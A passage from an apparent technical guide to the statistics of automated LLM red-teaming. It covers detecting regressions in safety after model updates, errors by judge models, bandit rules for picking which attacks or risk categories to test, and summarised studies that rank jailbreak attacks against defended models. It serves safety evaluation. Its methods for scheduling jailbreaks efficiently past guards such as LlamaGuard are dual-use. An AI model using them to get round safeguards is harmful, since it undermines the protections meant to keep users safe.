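Franco acknowledges a flaw in the comparison, which is that the attacker model also changed between the two rounds. A better attacker would probably have raised all the success rates, but while the rate for one-shot persuasion rose from 0.4% to 7.6%, the rate for child-safety requests under a search-based attack fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. This makes a real change in the target likely, though the new attacker could just be better at persuasion. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

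Part of the rise came from Fable 5.1 answering more often. It returned a non-empty response to 76% of attempts, compared with 56% for Fable 5. Among answered attempts, the search-based attack succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, a much smaller gap than in the raw figures. For persuasion, the gap stayed large, at 0.7% and 9.5%. An empty response still protects the user, so the overall regression is real, but the two attacks seem to have exposed different changes.

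The judges in Ford and colleagues' study changed between phases, from 17 annotators in the first to 12 in the second. Stricter annotators can't fully explain the results, because two model families got worse while the other two improved. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often than the older ones.

These cases don't show that updates usually weaken safeguards. *JailMeter* (2026) re-evaluated 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models with a single judge and found that attack success rates generally fell in newer models. Still, regressions happen often enough to justify a test after each update, and they can be confined to a few cells.

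### How many tests it takes to see a change

To compare two breach rates p₁ and p₂ from separate sets of tests, the number needed in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a rise from 2% to 4%, this is 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 tests per period. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 tests per period, and a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200.

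Few campaigns can run enough tests to detect a change in every cell. With 100 cells, detecting a doubling of the breach rate from 2% would take 114,000 tests per period, and about five cells would still appear to have changed by chance. If a cell goes from two breaches in 100 tests to four, it is reasonable to send more tests there, but the increase isn't enough to conclude that the breach rate has risen. Confirming the rise requires new tests, because the tests that first showed it are likely to overstate it.

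Rerunning the same prompts after an update can reduce the number needed. If every prompt that got past the layer before the update still does, about 400 prompts are enough to detect a rise from 2% to 4% in the share that get past. Usually some of the earlier successes no longer get past, so more prompts are needed.

Kaplan reports the smallest change each comparison could reliably detect, which is 2.8 standard errors (the same 1.96 plus 0.84). With 35 harmful requests, that was between 11 and 23 points. Qwen's refusal rate was 87% before fine-tuning, 79% after fine-tuning on correct medical advice, and 62% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. The 8-point drop is too small for this set to confirm. Kaplan also compared two runs of the same unchanged model to show how much the results vary by chance, which any red team can do with its own panel.

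### Tracking a rate over time

Testers who don't know when a change might happen need an estimate that gives recent results more weight. One way to do this is to multiply the stored numbers of breaches and tests by a factor such as 0.99 before adding each new result. The stored number of tests then levels off at 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, so the estimate uses the equivalent of about 100 tests. A result from 100 tests ago has 37% of its original weight. The discounted counts can be used directly in the Beta estimate.

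If the system discounts past results in every cell after each test, cells it has not visited gradually become uncertain again, and a selection rule that favours uncertainty is more likely to return to them. Discounting also makes the estimated breach rates noisier because they rest on less data, and at a 2% breach rate even 100 tests contain only about two breaches.

A simpler method is a sliding window, which counts only the most recent tests. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), a paper on choosing between companies that host the same AI models, uses a window of 200 results to approve a provider. It then uses a separate method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), to detect whether an approved provider gets worse.

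CUSUM adds up evidence of a change. To detect a rise from 2% to 4%, it works as follows:

1. Start a running total at zero.
2. After each breach, add ln(0.04/0.02), which is 0.693.
3. After each successful block, add ln(0.96/0.98), which is −0.021.
4. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, such as ln(100), or about 4.6.

While the breach rate stays at 2%, the total tends to drift back to zero. Seven breaches in 18 tests would set off the alarm. With these settings, a rise to 4% takes about 500 tests to detect on average, and a rise to 20% takes about 40. False alarms occur roughly once every 20,000 tests. For small changes, a change half as large takes about four times as long to detect. CUSUM needs fewer tests than the two-period comparison partly because it treats the 2% baseline as known. If that baseline is a rough estimate,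 the false-alarm rate can be much higher.

Repeating an ordinary significance test after every result is much less reliable, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), this raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams of evaluation results in which nothing changed. Page–Hinkley, a method similar to CUSUM, had a false-alarm rate of 8% after calibration but caught a subtle real change only 8% of the time.

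Li's own method caught the same change 97% of the time and raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams. It keeps a running score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by a new factor after each result. If nothing has changed, the factor averages 1 and the score has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, so testers can check it as often as they like.

None of these detectors identifies the cause of a change. If testers run one on the results of a directed campaign, it may raise an alarm because the selection rule has found a weak cell. They should run it on the fixed panel instead.

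Evidence from live systems is limited. Li built the streams from existing datasets, and Ford and colleagues measured each model family only twice. The largest live study, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), describes hourly checks of 189 commercial model endpoints over more than four months. Comparing the probabilities the models assigned to a single token revealed 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. This method can detect that a model has changed, but not whether it has become less safe. It could be a cheap way to decide when to rerun the fixed panel.

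### When the judge is wrong

A judge with a low error rate can still produce mostly false findings if real failures are rare. Suppose the target truly fails in 1% of tests, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 3% of harmless responses. In 10,000 tests, it will record 100 real failures and 297 false ones, so three-quarters of the recorded failures are mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula:

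expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Here α is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. In the example, the recorded ASR is about 4%. If a new version of the judge flags 5% of harmless responses instead of 3%, the ASR rises to about 6% with no change in the target.

Directed testing makes this worse because judges make more mistakes in some cells than in others. Suppose the target fails 2% of fraud tests and the judge scores every fraud test correctly. The target never fails a weapons test, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of its refusals there. A selection rule will send most of the budget to weapons, and more tests there will only make the false estimate look more certain. People should check a sample of the flagged responses in each cell before the rule gives that cell more tests.

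If testers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for α, but when failures are rare, a small error in the FPR can change the result substantially. With a recorded ASR of 3.97%, an FPR of 3% gives a true rate of 1%, while an FPR of 3.5% gives about 0.5%.

A 3% false-positive rate may be an underestimate. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on defending audio-language models, reports a human check of 500 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 responses that people considered safe (14%) and missed 3 of the 186 they considered unsafe.

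*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for 6,642 responses to attacks that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than guessing. The sample left out the obvious refusals that the first judge had scored as safe, so the study doesn't show that judges do this badly on all responses. But a directed campaign relies on flagged responses to decide where to attack next.

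Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's false positives, since each attempt is another chance to get one. In one comparison from the same paper, an attack that tries thousands of random variations had the highest ASR before correction for these errors and the lowest after it. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

### What counts as success

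Judges also disagree because they apply different definitions of failure. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (*What Counts as Attack Success?*, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They also ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models, and the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator.

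The choice of evaluator could reverse the ranking of the models. One evaluator rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable, by 4.4% to 1.9%, and another rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable, by 7.7% to 3.5%. A human annotator found little difference between the two models. The second evaluator had flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the annotator considered harmless, and 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. A directed campaign that used this evaluator would have moved toward requests that Llama-3 was correctly refusing.

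Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure those quantities validly. They illustrate the first condition with an earlier study that reported an ASR of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack was counted as successful on a request if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the second was judged on only one response per request. Even an attack that works 1% of the time will almost always succeed at least once in 392 attempts.

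The second condition can fail even if testers use the same judge throughout. In another of their examples, two systems both truly fail 50% of the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them, it reports an ASR of 46% for one and 60% for the other. An update that changes a model's writing style could have the same effect, so testers should remeasure the judge's errors after a major update.

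### When the judge changes

Replacing a judge can change results a great deal. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes an upgrade from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 in a system that scored research proposals. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top selection changed. Newer judges aren't reliably better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of MiniMax M2 as judges of response quality and found no significant improvement between them.

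A judge may also change without notice. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that a strong effect measured with GPT-4o as evaluator in May 2026 was absent from all eight repeat runs in June, although the protocol and the dated model name were the same. The paper concludes that the provider had silently updated the model.

Li's solution is an anchor set, a collection of responses that people have already labelled. The current judge rescores them at regular intervals. Because the responses and labels never change, a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge. Li used 200 anchors and rechecked one after every five ordinary items. When a stricter scoring prompt made the product appear to get worse, the method correctly attributed the apparent decline to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on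 one dataset and in every run on another. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, the method was too slow, and it wrongly attributed the change in scores to the product in 48 of 60 runs with a simulated change of judge.

Li's anchors covered the quality of chatbot answers and summaries, so a red team would need its own. These should include refusals that discuss dangerous subjects, and responses that begin with a refusal then provide the harmful content. Franco read a sample of confirmed failures and found that about a fifth opened with refusing, defensive or educational language.

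## Deciding where the next test goes

Once people have checked a sample of the judge's verdicts, testers have a usable estimate of the failure rate in each cell. Statisticians call the choice of the next test a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler at slot machines with unknown payouts who must split a limited number of coins between trying new machines and playing the best one so far.

### Four rules and three cells

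Suppose a campaign has run 68 tests in three cells. Each cell's posterior mean is the mean of its Beta distribution, starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior. The last three columns show the results of applying two of the selection rules to the same record.

| Cell | Failures / tests | Posterior mean | UCB score, c = 0.5 | UCB score, c = 2 | Chance of highest Thompson draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 / 60 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 23% |
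| B | 1 / 5 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 2.04 | 51% |
| C | 0 / 3 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 2.37 | 26% |

The simplest rule is a fixed ranking. Testers order the cells by their historical priors and work down the list regardless of new results, so the 68 tests in the table would not change the order. Choosing the next test takes no effort, and the rule works well if the target resembles those in earlier campaigns.

Another rule is to always test the worst cell. If testers go by observed failure rates, A and B tie at 20%, and C will never get another test, because its rate is zero and theirs can never fall to zero. But a cell with a true failure rate of 20% has a 51% chance of showing no failures in three tests, so C may be as weak as the others.

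Using posterior means gives C a better chance of being tested. The rule starts with B. If B's next three tests find nothing, its mean drops to 0.25, 0.22 and then 0.20, and the rule moves to A. If A keeps failing about a fifth of the time, its mean stays just above 0.20, and the rule may never return to B or C.

Upper confidence bounds (UCB) avoid this by adding a bonus for uncertainty:

score = observed failure rate + c√(ln n / n_cell).

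Here n is the total number of tests, n_cell is the number in that cell, and c sets how strongly the rule favours cells with few tests. The rule picks B when c is 0.5 and C when c is 2. In the second case, if the test of C finds no failure, C's score falls to 2.06, still just ahead of B's, so the rule tests C again. After another clean result, C's score drops to 1.84 and B is next. With c at 2, the bonuses for B and C are larger than any possible failure rate, so the rule mostly evens out the number of tests. If B kept failing at 20%, the rule would not return to A until B had about as many tests as A.

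Thompson sampling has no such setting. It takes a random draw from each cell's Beta distribution and tests the cell with the highest draw. C gets the highest draw about a quarter of the time, although it has never failed. The next table shows four successive choices, with invented draws and results.

| Step | Draw for A | Draw for B | Draw for C | Cell tested | Result | Cell's new mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
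| 1 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.31 | C | No failure | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.08 | B | Failure | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.12 | B | No failure | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.15 | A | No failure | 0.21 |

One failure raised B's mean by nine percentage points, while the result in A hardly changed A's mean. As a cell collects more results, its draws vary less, so the rule automatically explores less. Thompson sampling also suits campaigns that run tests in batches, because testers can make new draws for each test. UCB would pick the same cell for the whole batch unless testers updated the counts between tests.

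### The rules on real targets

In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) compared these rules while preparing for an Amazon red-teaming contest. They had seven attack strategies for getting AI models to produce malicious code or explanations. In each trial, they first ran 200 conversations divided evenly among the strategies, then used one rule to choose the strategy for 200 more. Their epsilon-greedy rule picked the best strategy so far 70% of the time and a random one 30%. The table shows the ASR in the second set of conversations.

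| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 78% | 29% | 80% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| UCB, c = 2 | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

Directing the tests helped most against Claude. On Llama, most strategies already worked at least 79% of the time under the even split, so choosing among them carefully helped little. The differences among the three learning rules on Llama and Nova are small enough to be noise in a sample of 200 conversations.

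The rules distributed their tests very differently, even when their success rates were similar. On Llama, epsilon-greedy sent 147 of its 200 conversations to one strategy. Thompson sampling sent 121 to the same strategy and none to two others. UCB never sent more than 57 to any one strategy. Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the contest because they wanted to keep testing a range of strategies.

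They also tried the rules on a second choice, which of ten categories of harmful request to pursue. UCB split the tests almost evenly, giving each category between 8.7% and 11.6%, because each had too few results for UCB's bonuses to shrink. They used epsilon-greedy for that choice instead. *Red-Bandit* (2025) likewise reports that its adaptive selection beat a rival method only when the budget allowed enough exploration. With thousands of options, most would never be tested, so testers need a learned predictor rather than a separate count for each option.

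### Weighting by severity and cost

A failure that lets an agent make an irreversible payment matters more than one that produces a rude reply. Testers can include this by ranking cells on

severity × failure rate / cost per test,

where the failure rate is the posterior mean, the UCB score or the Thompson draw, depending on the rule. In the three-cell example, suppose that failures in C are five times as serious as those in A or B. Using posterior means, C's value becomes 1.0, well ahead of B at 0.29 and A at 0.21. If each test in C also costs ten times as much, perhaps because it involves a long task with many tool calls, C's value falls to 0.10 and it comes last.

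Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tried severity weighting as a way to choose reliability tests for an AI airline agent. The study involved no attacks, but the allocation problem is the same. They recorded 824 trials of 70 scenarios, then replayed the records to see which failures each allocation rule would have found. A failure scored 5 points if the scenario called for an irreversible action, 3 or 4 if it called for another change to a booking, and 1 if it only involved looking something up. The table gives each rule's points as a share of the maximum possible with the same budget.

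| Rule | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 25% | 26% | 37% | 81% |
| Highest failure rate, 10% random | 67% | 76% | 70% | 100% |
| Highest severity × failure rate, 10% random | 82% | 81% | 83% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling × severity | 82% | 78% | 90% | 100% |
| Same, with scenario features | 86% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

At 50 trials, weighting by severity accounted for much of the gain over the plain failure-rate rule. Thompson sampling added nothing further at 50 trials but improved results at 300. The version in the last row also used features of each scenario, such as whether it involved a payment, to predict failures in scenarios it had not yet tried. This gave a small advantage at 50 and 100 trials, which disappeared once the scenarios had results of their own.

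None of these rules used cost to choose the next test. At 50 trials, the last one still found five times as many severity points per dollar as the even split, although the cost figures cover only the simulated customer, not the agent.

Two features of the study favour concentrated testing. Each repeated failure of the same scenario earned full points, and each scenario had only 6 to 17 recorded trials, so every rule eventually had to move on to another scenario, which a live campaign would not force it to do. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also warn that a mistaken severity score could direct tests away from the scenarios with the worst consequences.

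### A reserve for random tests

The even split in that study put about a third of its trials into scenarios that never failed, while Thompson sampling with severity weights put 3% of its first 50 trials there. Some of those trials would still be worth running in a real campaign, because nobody knows in advance which scenarios never fail.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark on Qwen 2.5 7B, five times each. The judge found no failure for 4,923 of them. In a separate run with 150 responses per prompt, 790 of those apparently safe prompts (16%) produced at least one failure. The figure for Gemma 3n E4B was 3.8%. Some of these failures are probably the judge's mistakes, since its labels matched a human's on only 80% of a sample and it had 150 chances to flag each prompt. Still, five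 clean results are a poor reason to drop a prompt or a cell.

A reserve is a set share of the budget spent on cells regardless of their results. These tests can correct for an unlucky start in a cell and reveal a weakness that appears in a neglected cell after an update. Their results also do not depend on the selection rule, which helps later when testers report failure rates.

The reserve has to be large enough for the number of cells. In the three-cell example, a 10% reserve in a campaign of 300 tests gives C about ten more tests. If C's true failure rate is 20%, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will fail. With 100 cells and 1,000 tests, the same 10% reserve averages one test per cell, and if testers pick the cells at random, about 37 cells will get none of the reserved tests. If testers work through the cells in rotation instead, each cell gets one.

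Some options may be tested only when they are picked at random. In Horal and colleagues' trial on Llama, epsilon-greedy's six less favoured strategies received between 6 and 11 conversations each, and its 30% random share alone would have given each about nine.

Testers can also set a minimum number of tests for each cell before they start directing tests toward the weakest ones. *FailureScope* (2026), a method for diagnosing language models' weaknesses, requires at least three tests per cluster of tasks. Three tests will usually expose a cell that fails half the time, but they are too few to reliably detect the lower failure rates common in a well-defended target. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury say that a scenario with few trials should count as unexamined rather than safe.

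### Counting only new failures

All the rules so far count a repeated failure as another success for the tester. A tester that follows them and finds one working attack will therefore keep using it, much as Perez and colleagues' strongest attacker kept returning to the word "invisible".

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, measured the effect of rewarding variety. They trained a questioner model to make another model answer questions about photographs wrongly. When they rewarded wrong answers and penalised invalid questions, 66.7% of the valid questions succeeded, but the questioner relied on a few templates such as "How many". They then reduced the reward for questions that resembled earlier successes on the same image or opened with a common pair of words. The success rate fell to 47.6%, while the number of distinct skills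 tested rose from 108 to 126.

Changing the reward works when testers are training an attacker model. When they are choosing among cells, they can estimate how likely the next test is to reveal something new. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, developed a rule for this, originally to find dangerous combinations of faults in power grids. It uses an estimate that I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised while breaking German ciphers:

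chance of a new failure ≈ types of failure seen exactly once / tests in the cell.

If many types have appeared only once, the cell probably contains others that have not appeared yet. If every type has appeared several times, the cell is probably nearly exhausted. The rule, called Good-UCB, adds an uncertainty bonus of C√(ln(4t) / n_cell), where t is the number of the next test and C is a constant.

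Suppose cell A's 12 failures come from three faults, which appeared six, four and two times. No fault appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of finding a new fault there is zero. Cell B's only failure gives it an estimate of 1/5, and cell C's estimate is 0/3. With the constant C set to 0.5, as in one of the paper's simulations, the scores are 0.15 for cell A, 0.73 for cell B and 0.68 for cell C, so the next test goes to cell B.

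If B fails again in the same way, its one known fault has now appeared twice, so its estimate drops from 1/5 to 0/6. Its score falls to 0.48, and the next test goes to cell C. Under ordinary Thompson sampling, the same failure would have made another test of B more likely, because B's mean would have risen from 0.29 to 0.38.

Bubeck and colleagues also calculated how many draws this can save. In one of their examples, seven sources each hold the same large number of items, N, and the share of interesting items halves from one source to the next, from 51.2% in the richest to 0.8% in the poorest. Their formulas imply that drawing from each source in turn takes about 27.5 × N draws before undiscovered interesting items make up no more than 1% of any source. Good-UCB takes about 13.2 × N, roughly half as many. It would save no draws if all the sources were equally rich.

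A poor choice of cell also does less harm when only new failures count, because the tester can still find the failures in the better cell later and recover part of the loss.

The method depends on a rule for deciding whether two failures are the same. If the rule treats paraphrases as different, nearly every failure appears exactly once and the estimate becomes the ordinary failure rate. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) groups failures by similarity of meaning after a panel of judge models has confirmed them, then uses a bandit to choose which groups to sample for retraining. The bandit's reward is the retrained model's performance on validation data, so collecting repeats that don't improve the model doesn't raise the reward.

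### Thirty attacks and five attempts

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) isolates the effect of selection by having every policy choose from the same library of 30 published jailbreak attacks. For each of 100 harmful requests, a policy ranks the attacks, and the testers try up to five in that order, stopping at the first success. The targets were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2.

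The study also tested GPT-5.2 with three added defences, one at a time. Backtranslation uses a model's response to infer a request that could have led to it, which can expose a disguised purpose. SmoothLLM runs several altered copies of the prompt and combines the results. LlamaGuard is a guard classifier.

Four policies competed:

- **Fixed ranking** sorts the attacks by historical prior. The priors came from 50 other requests, with no added defence.
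- **Guided ranking** asks GPT-4o to order the attacks for each request. GPT-4o sees the historical rates and descriptions of the attacks and the target.
- **Thompson sampling** starts from the historical rates and updates them after each request.
- **The combined policy** takes GPT-4o's ranking and adjusts it using the results of earlier requests.

In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of requests on which the first attack succeeded, and the second is the percentage on which at least one of the five attacks succeeded. Figures for the two learning policies are averages over five different orderings of the requests.

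| Target | Fixed ranking | Guided ranking | Thompson sampling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92 / 99 | 92 / 99 | 86.2 / 99 | 92 / 99 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59 / 90 | 59 / 90 | 49.8 / 87 | 55 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 / 77 | 39 / 79 | 43.2 / 77.6 | 44 / 79.8 |
| GPT-5.2 + Backtranslation | 12 / 62 | 31 / 67 | 25.4 / 62.2 | 39 / 67 |
| GPT-5.2 + SmoothLLM | 27 / 51 | 27 / 54 | 26.2 / 54.8 | 27.6 / 55 |
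| GPT-5.2 + LlamaGuard | 3 / 19 | 5 / 28 | 5.4 / 25.4 | 14 / 34.6 |

Using history to rank the attacks helped most on undefended GPT-5.2. Within five attempts, random order succeeded on 19% of requests and the fixed ranking on 77%. The ranking helped less on weaker targets, where more of the attacks worked. It raised the success rate from 74% to 90% on Gemma and from 83% to 99% on DeepSeek.

A fixed ranking of attacks by past success can become outdated when a defence is added. With LlamaGuard added, the ranking's success rate on GPT-5.2 fell from 77% to 19%. The guard made the target harder to attack and changed which attacks worked best. The attack with the best historical record dropped out of the top ten, and the one ranked seventh became the most effective. The combined policy reached 34.6%, nearly twice the fixed ranking's rate. The study tested random order only on undefended targets,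 so it doesn't show whether the fixed ranking was still better than chance with the guard in place.

Learning did not always help. On Gemma, Thompson sampling did worse than the fixed ranking, both on the first attempt and within five. On DeepSeek, it lost almost six points on the first attempt, and every policy reached 99% within five. The combined policy also lost four points on the first attempt against Gemma. In these cases the historical order was already good, and exploring meant trying worse attacks first.

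The study probably made this loss larger by giving each historical rate the weight of only five tests, although each rate came from 50 requests. With so little weight, about 28% of draws would rank an attack that had worked 40% of the time above one that had worked 60% of the time. More weight would have helped on Gemma and DeepSeek but would have slowed learning behind LlamaGuard, where the old rates were wrong.

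Against Backtranslation, most of the benefit came from GPT-4o's ranking, which raised the success rate within five attempts from 62% to 67%. Adding feedback did not raise that rate further, but it did raise first-attempt success from 31% to 39%. Against LlamaGuard, feedback added 6.6 percentage points to the success rate within five attempts.

The combined policy's corrections are fairly weak. It scores GPT-4o's first choice 30 and its last choice 1, then adds

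ln[(1 + past successes) / (1 + past failures)].

An attack that has failed in all 20 attempts loses about three points and so drops about three places. The policy also fixes the order before each request begins, so a failure on the first attempt can't change which attack is tried second. An attack that GPT-4o wrongly ranks first could therefore use up an attempt on many requests before the policy drops it from the first five.

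Feedback was more valuable when there was no history. On undefended GPT-5.2, Thompson sampling had no historical rates to start from, so it had to learn which attacks worked during the 100 requests. It succeeded within five attempts on 64% of requests, compared with 55% for GPT-4o's ranking alone and 61% for the combined policy.

**Token use by the selector.** On undefended GPT-5.2, the selector, GPT-4o, used about 11,900 tokens per request to rank the attacks, while the attacks themselves used between 2,400 and 3,500, depending on the policy. About 90% of the selector's input came from a cache, because the attack descriptions don't change between requests, and providers usually charge less for cached tokens. The combined policy saved about 1,100 attack tokens per request compared with the fixed ranking, far fewer than the selector used. Thompson sampling needs no selector calls, and on this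 target it came within about two points of the combined policy.

The order of the requests also affected the results. Thompson sampling's success rate within five attempts varied by 2 to 8 points across the five orders, depending on the target and defence. The combined policy's rate varied by at most 2 points. With only 100 requests, small gaps between policies could be due to chance, but the improvement against LlamaGuard is much larger.

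The study's measure suits a campaign whose goal is one success per request. It does not penalize a policy for using the same attack on all 100 requests, so the results do not show which policy would find the largest number of distinct failures.

### CART

Microsoft's CART, short for Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming, uses Thompson sampling in a complete red-teaming system. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe a campaign that starts by running one test in each of 12 risk categories. About a quarter of all tests use a case from an existing benchmark. For the rest, Thompson sampling picks the risk category, and a separate step picks a way of testing it. After the initial scan, this step favours strategies for pursuing a known weakness 55% of the time.

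Thompson sampling in CART counts every failure, including repeats. To limit repetition, the system shows the attacker model short summaries of the 12 most recent tests and the five with the highest risk scores. It also tells the model to change at least three features, such as the setting, language or format. A pattern can return after it drops out of those summaries.

In one run of 99 tests, the initial scan of 12 found no failures. The 13th test exposed a failure in "cascading hallucination", where a model accepts an earlier falsehood and builds on it. That category then had one failure in two tests and a posterior mean failure rate of 0.50, compared with 0.33 for each of the other eleven. Of the 87 tests after the initial scan, 58 (67%) went to the two weakest categories.

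Zhang and colleagues compared CART with static replay, which sends each benchmark prompt to the target unchanged. They tested seven target models on three collections of cases, covering reported AI threats, harmful requests, and tasks for agents with tools. Every target with a baseline had a higher failure rate and a higher average risk score under CART. For GLM-5.2, the failure rate on harmful requests was 15 points higher. The widest gap was on agent tasks, where static replay found almost no failures. CART directed most of its tests there to one category, malicious tool registration, in which an attacker offers the agent a rogue tool.

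These results show that the whole system finds more failures than replay, but not how much of the gain comes from targeting. Unlike replay, CART changes where the tests go and has an attacker model write new ones. A prompt that adds a realistic setting to an old benchmark case might succeed more often even if CART chose the category at random.

An experiment in the same paper suggests that the writing has a large effect. Zhang and colleagues kept Kimi K2.6 as the target and tried all 49 pairings of seven attacker models with seven judges. CART's selection rule was the same throughout, but the average failure rate ranged from 12.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the attacker to 57.8% with GPT-5.5. The choice of attacker accounted for 74% of the variation in the results, and the choice of judge for 6%. Static replay produced failure rates between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the judge.

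The benchmark of harmful requests also mainly tests whether a model will comply, whereas CART's categories include hallucination, overconfidence and refusing harmless requests. On that benchmark, several of these categories had high failure rates under CART, while ordinary jailbreaks had one of the lowest. So some of the extra failures are faults that the original prompts were not meant to expose.

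Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show how much each component contributes, and they report no confidence intervals. To test targeting directly, researchers could run CART twice with the same attacker model, judge, benchmark cases and budget, choosing risk categories by Thompson sampling in one run and at random in the other. The difference in the number of distinct failures would be the gain from targeting.

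## Choosing among generated tests with a learned predictor of failure

CART chooses among 12 risk categories, few enough to keep a separate count of failures for each. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with far more options. It can pair any of 50,500 harmful requests with any of 13,311 jailbreak tactics, which makes about 672 million combinations, or more than 8 trillion with two tactics per request.

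With so many generated tests to choose from, keeping a separate failure count for each one doesn't help. A failure predictor uses the result of each test to estimate the results of similar tests that nobody has run.

### From counts to predictions

The system compares tests by their features. Some features are simple measurements, such as length. Most predictors for language models also use an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Features can also be descriptions in words. SURF, a tool presented in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), describes prompts by attributes of their meaning and gradually favours the combinations that make the target misbehave.

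The campaign then repeats these steps:

1. Gather a set of candidate tests, or of instructions for writing them.
2. Convert each candidate to features.
3. Predict each candidate's chance of exposing a failure, along with the uncertainty of that prediction.
4. Use both numbers to pick a candidate, for example by Thompson sampling.
5. Run the test, have the judge score the response, and update the predictor.

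Only the last step uses the target, so the system can compare hundreds of candidates for every test it runs.

One common predictor is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar tests have similar failure rates. With only one earlier test to learn from, its prediction for a new candidate is

prediction = m + w × s × (y − m).

Here m is the failure rate the testers expected at the start, and y is 1 if the earlier test exposed a failure and 0 otherwise. The similarity between the two tests, s, runs from 0 to 1. The weight w is below 1 because a single result is partly luck. The standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty, is v√(1 − ws²), where v is its starting value.

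The table shows three candidates with invented values of m = 0.10, w = 0.5 and v = 0.30.

| Candidate | Prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of 0.8 to a test that exposed a failure | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Similarity of 0.8 to a test that found nothing | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Unlike any earlier test | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Nobody has run any of these candidates, but a failure on another test has raised the first candidate's predicted chance of failure from 10% to 46%. Thompson sampling would choose that candidate most of the time and occasionally try one of the others. A real system combines the results of all earlier tests and learns from them which features matter.

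### Whether similar prompts fail alike

The method works only if failures cluster among tests with similar features. Broadwater and Broadwater tested this on the benchmark prompts that had shown no failure in five responses. They trained a predictor on the five-response results, using an embedding of each prompt and 35 simple text measurements such as readability. The predictor then ranked the apparently safe prompts, and the separate run of 150 responses showed which of them could fail. The training data for each prediction excluded prompts with the same intent, so the predictor could not just recognise a rewording.

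The table shows how many of these hidden failures each ranking placed in its top tenth, relative to a random choice.

| Ranking | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| Longest prompt first | 0.82× | 1.64× |
| Similarity to the five nearest failing prompts | 2.40× | 1.68× |
| Share of the 20 nearest prompts that failed | 2.31× | 1.82× |
| Trained predictor | 2.54× | 1.87× |

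For Qwen, 41% of the prompts in the predictor's top tenth turned out to fail, compared with 16% of all the apparently safe prompts. The two nearest-neighbour rules performed nearly as well as the trained predictor, so a red team could get most of the benefit from an embedding and a simple average. Prompt length was a poor substitute, since it helped on Gemma but did worse than chance on Qwen.

About three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth of scores, so a low score is not evidence of safety. The same automated judge supplied both the training labels and the final results, so the predictor may have partly learned the judge's tendencies. The prompts came from a benchmark and the two models are small, so the result may not apply to attacks on a well-defended system.

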